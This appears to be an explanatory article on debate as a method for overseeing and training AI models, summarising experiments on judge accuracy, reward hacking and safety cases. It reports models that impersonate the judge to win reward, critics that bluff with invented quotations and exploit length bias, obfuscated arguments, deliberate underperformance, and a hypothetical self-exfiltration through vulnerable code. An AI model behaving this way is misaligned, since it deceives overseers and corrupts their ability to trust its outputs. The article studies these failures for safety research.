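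Showing the judge a single argument worked no better than showing it none, which is a poor result for ordinary RLHF. Letting the judge question the agent gave much worse results. Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but they tested only one small judge model, and people who question an adviser may do better.

The score difference describes the rewards available before training. Sudhir and colleagues obtained the false arguments by instructing models to defend wrong answers, so they had to assume that these models argue much as a dishonest model would. A model trained for thousands of steps against the same judge may argue quite differently.

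### Better debaters and the judge

Researchers can guess what training will do before running it by making the debaters more persuasive and checking whether the judge becomes more or less accurate. Training a model to win debates should also improve the verdicts if accuracy rises, but will probably make them a less reliable training signal if accuracy falls.

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that selecting more persuasive arguments for the debaters made judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues, reviewing this work, call the direction of the debate trend ambiguous for the strongest debaters in the study, which were at the level of GPT-4. They also note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar trend in 2024 on reading questions but could not reproduce it on other kinds of task. The evidence is therefore best for questions about stories hidden from the judge, where a more skilful debater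 can help by finding better quotations.

Selecting good arguments from an unchanged model is also milder than training, because it can only pick from what the model would have written anyway. Training can make a rare trick common. An earlier attempt to train debaters, by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to report such an improvement. Arnesen and colleagues used the QuALITY stories, which only the debaters could read. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts.

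The debaters first learned from transcripts of earlier human and GPT-4 debates, then practised against themselves. On each of the trained debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training then made the speech with the higher reward in each pair more likely.

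Arnesen and colleagues modified the usual training method so that the size of the difference mattered. They converted two rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

1/(1 + *e*^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

A pair of speeches with rewards of 0.7 and 0.6 gives a target of 67%, while a pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 gives more than 99%. The researchers generated 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds and trained the debaters on both sets in the second round. The debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers.

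The table shows how the models changed between the end of the first stage and the end of training. The researchers tested them on 433 questions.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Success at persuading the judge | Won 31% of debates against other versions, then 67% | Persuaded the judge 36% of the time, then 50% |
| Judge accuracy | Rose by 4 points | No clear trend |
| Words quoted from the story | Rose by 96% | Fell by 70% (barely significant) |

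Debaters and consultants both learned to win, but only the debaters became more useful to the judge. By the end of training, 98% of the material a consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

The consultants also seem to have learned habits that suited one particular judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The debaters' success rates with the original judge and GPT-4o were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), while the consultants' were only moderately correlated (0.51). This is some evidence that the debaters improved in ways that would convince judges in general, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share many weaknesses.

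Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% with double consultancy (two separate cases side by side), 72% with ensembled consultancy and 68% with a single consultant. The judge was as accurate with one-round debates, which allowed no rebuttal, as with two-round ones, so the benefit of debate training in this study probably came from better evidence.

A 4-point gain after so little training is encouraging, and it did not come at the judge's expense. But the experimenters assigned the answers, so the debaters could not learn to choose the true one. The experiment shows that debate training can make the difference between the cases for truth and falsehood clearer, but not that a model with a free choice would become more honest.

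### Training a model to please its judge

The danger in training against a fixed judge is familiar from RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models that nobody had instructed to mislead. Kenton and colleagues summarize it as showing that RLHF can reward convincing but factually flawed answers.

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate reduces this problem in training. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Another copy, called Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training updated the model that played both roles but not the judge.

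The main baseline was the same training without Bob. The ceiling came from a run that rewarded Alice for matching the reference answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on reference answers. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is usually measured from the weak supervisor's performance instead. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems itself, so by that definition PGR would be 76% with debate and 56% without it. Both methods look successful when compared with the judge, so measuring what Bob added requires comparing debate with training without him.

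The 2-point difference in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues say their statistics overstate the certainty because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising, whereas with Bob her accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so comparing only peak scores makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice.

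To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and TN are the numbers of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

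In the 1,000-question example, the protocol's verdicts have an MCC of 0.37. A judge who accepts everything is more accurate than the protocol but has an MCC of 0 by convention, because the formula gives 0/0. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

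Bob was not especially honest either. In the main runs he was told to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also quibbled over wording. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The result therefore supports a carefully balanced form of debate, and that balance may be hard to find on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy.

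A second exchange made no difference with the standard judge but helped with a weaker one. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, the judge stayed more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of the main debate runs. Experiments on fixed answers, like those in which Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttal, may therefore understate its value in training.

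It is less clear that Bob needs to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one, so Kenton and colleagues consider joint training essential. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of many outputs, where critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. The two results may not conflict, since selection is weaker than training, but a fixed critic takes less compute and belongs among the baselines.

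### A worse judge can still teach

The judge does not have to remain accurate to produce a useful training signal. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy rose anyway.

Suppose an aggressive critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. If the model is right 88% of the time, only 38% of the judge's verdicts are correct, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer still gets an average reward of 0.30 and a wrong one only 0.05, so the model does better by being right. Training with this protocol might therefore improve the model, even though the verdicts are useless for deciding which answers to trust.

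The signal is still fragile. Most right answers receive no reward, which slows learning, and the model could gain more by learning a trick that gets half of its wrong answers accepted. The critic's behaviour is a separate problem if the developer deploys the same model, because it has practised making false objections.

### Failures that an average hides

Test accuracy is an average, but training can concentrate on the few cases where the judge fails. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future studies look at a protocol's lowest score differences as well as the average. They give the example of a model that needs to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its overseers to copy itself out of their control.

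A known failure of this kind in debate is the obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Suppose the argument has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. If the honest debater can only pick a step at random, the judge will find the error 0.5% of the time. The other 99.5% of the time, the judge sees a step that holds up, just as with a sound argument.

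This undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The problem would also be hard to notice in an ordinary experiment. If a judge is 85% accurate on most questions but 50% accurate on the 2% that allow obfuscated arguments, its overall accuracy is 84.3%. The difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard error of a study with 1,000 questions, about 1.1 points. But training a model against this judge rewards it for using obfuscated arguments wherever it can, so the 2% could grow.

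Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, has written that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper have lacked the power to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He wants new datasets that probe for it. Until those exist, the fact that published debates don't contain obfuscated arguments is weak evidence that training would not produce them.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical remedy called prover–estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each, so it does not have to identify exactly which one is false. The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. One that Irving lists is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. The prover must also be able to answer the smaller claims correctly,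 which a model that reached its conclusion by intuition may be unable to do.

The first attempt to train language models with this protocol was discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still report misaligned incentives.

A judge's ordinary biases can cause trouble even when every argument is short. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. A trick that works on one judge will fail if the other jurors do not share that judge's weakness.

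Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven judges. Human juries with votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards, the best result for any human group in the study. Among AI judges, no form of jury significantly improved accuracy. When copies of similar models deliberated, lone judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed. The debaters were not in training, so the experiment did not test whether a jury is harder to exploit over time.

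### What else a safety argument needs

Even a protocol with good rewards would not be enough to show that the trained model is safe. Buhl and colleagues worked through the remaining steps in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a post summarising the sketch, Hilton and colleagues say that debate would have to be combined with guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. With all three, debate would solve outer alignment, meaning that the rewards would favour the behaviour the developers want.

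Exploration matters because training can reinforce only what the model does. A model that always withheld its best answer would never earn the higher reward for giving it. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this in 2026 by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower than in ordinary runs, but training raised it to a similar peak. She sometimes solved the problem correctly despite the instruction, and those solutions earned more reward. A model that had learned to underperform consistently because of its own goals would produce fewer correct solutions for training to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues left models with learned misalignment to later work.

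The safety case also assumes that training converges, so that the model ends up close to its best strategy. In the same experiments, accuracy under debate training levelled off about 40% of the way through, below the accuracy achieved with reference answers. The researchers do not know why. In a separate run, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on, and he improved only slowly. He did learn to classify solutions accurately when his reward depended directly on the correct verdict. Being able to recognise correct solutions was therefore not enough for him to learn quickly how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

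Good human input means that the people or models at the end of the process judge the simplest claims correctly. A debate can reduce a hard question to an easier one, but if the judge is systematically wrong about the easier question, the debaters will learn to steer the debate towards it.

Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". Elasky and colleagues say they test only a narrower prerequisite, namely whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate labels on tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues' training results go further, but they too come from mathematics, where the correctness of a step doesn't depend on who judges it. Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning on tasks that involve value judgments or have no clear answer.
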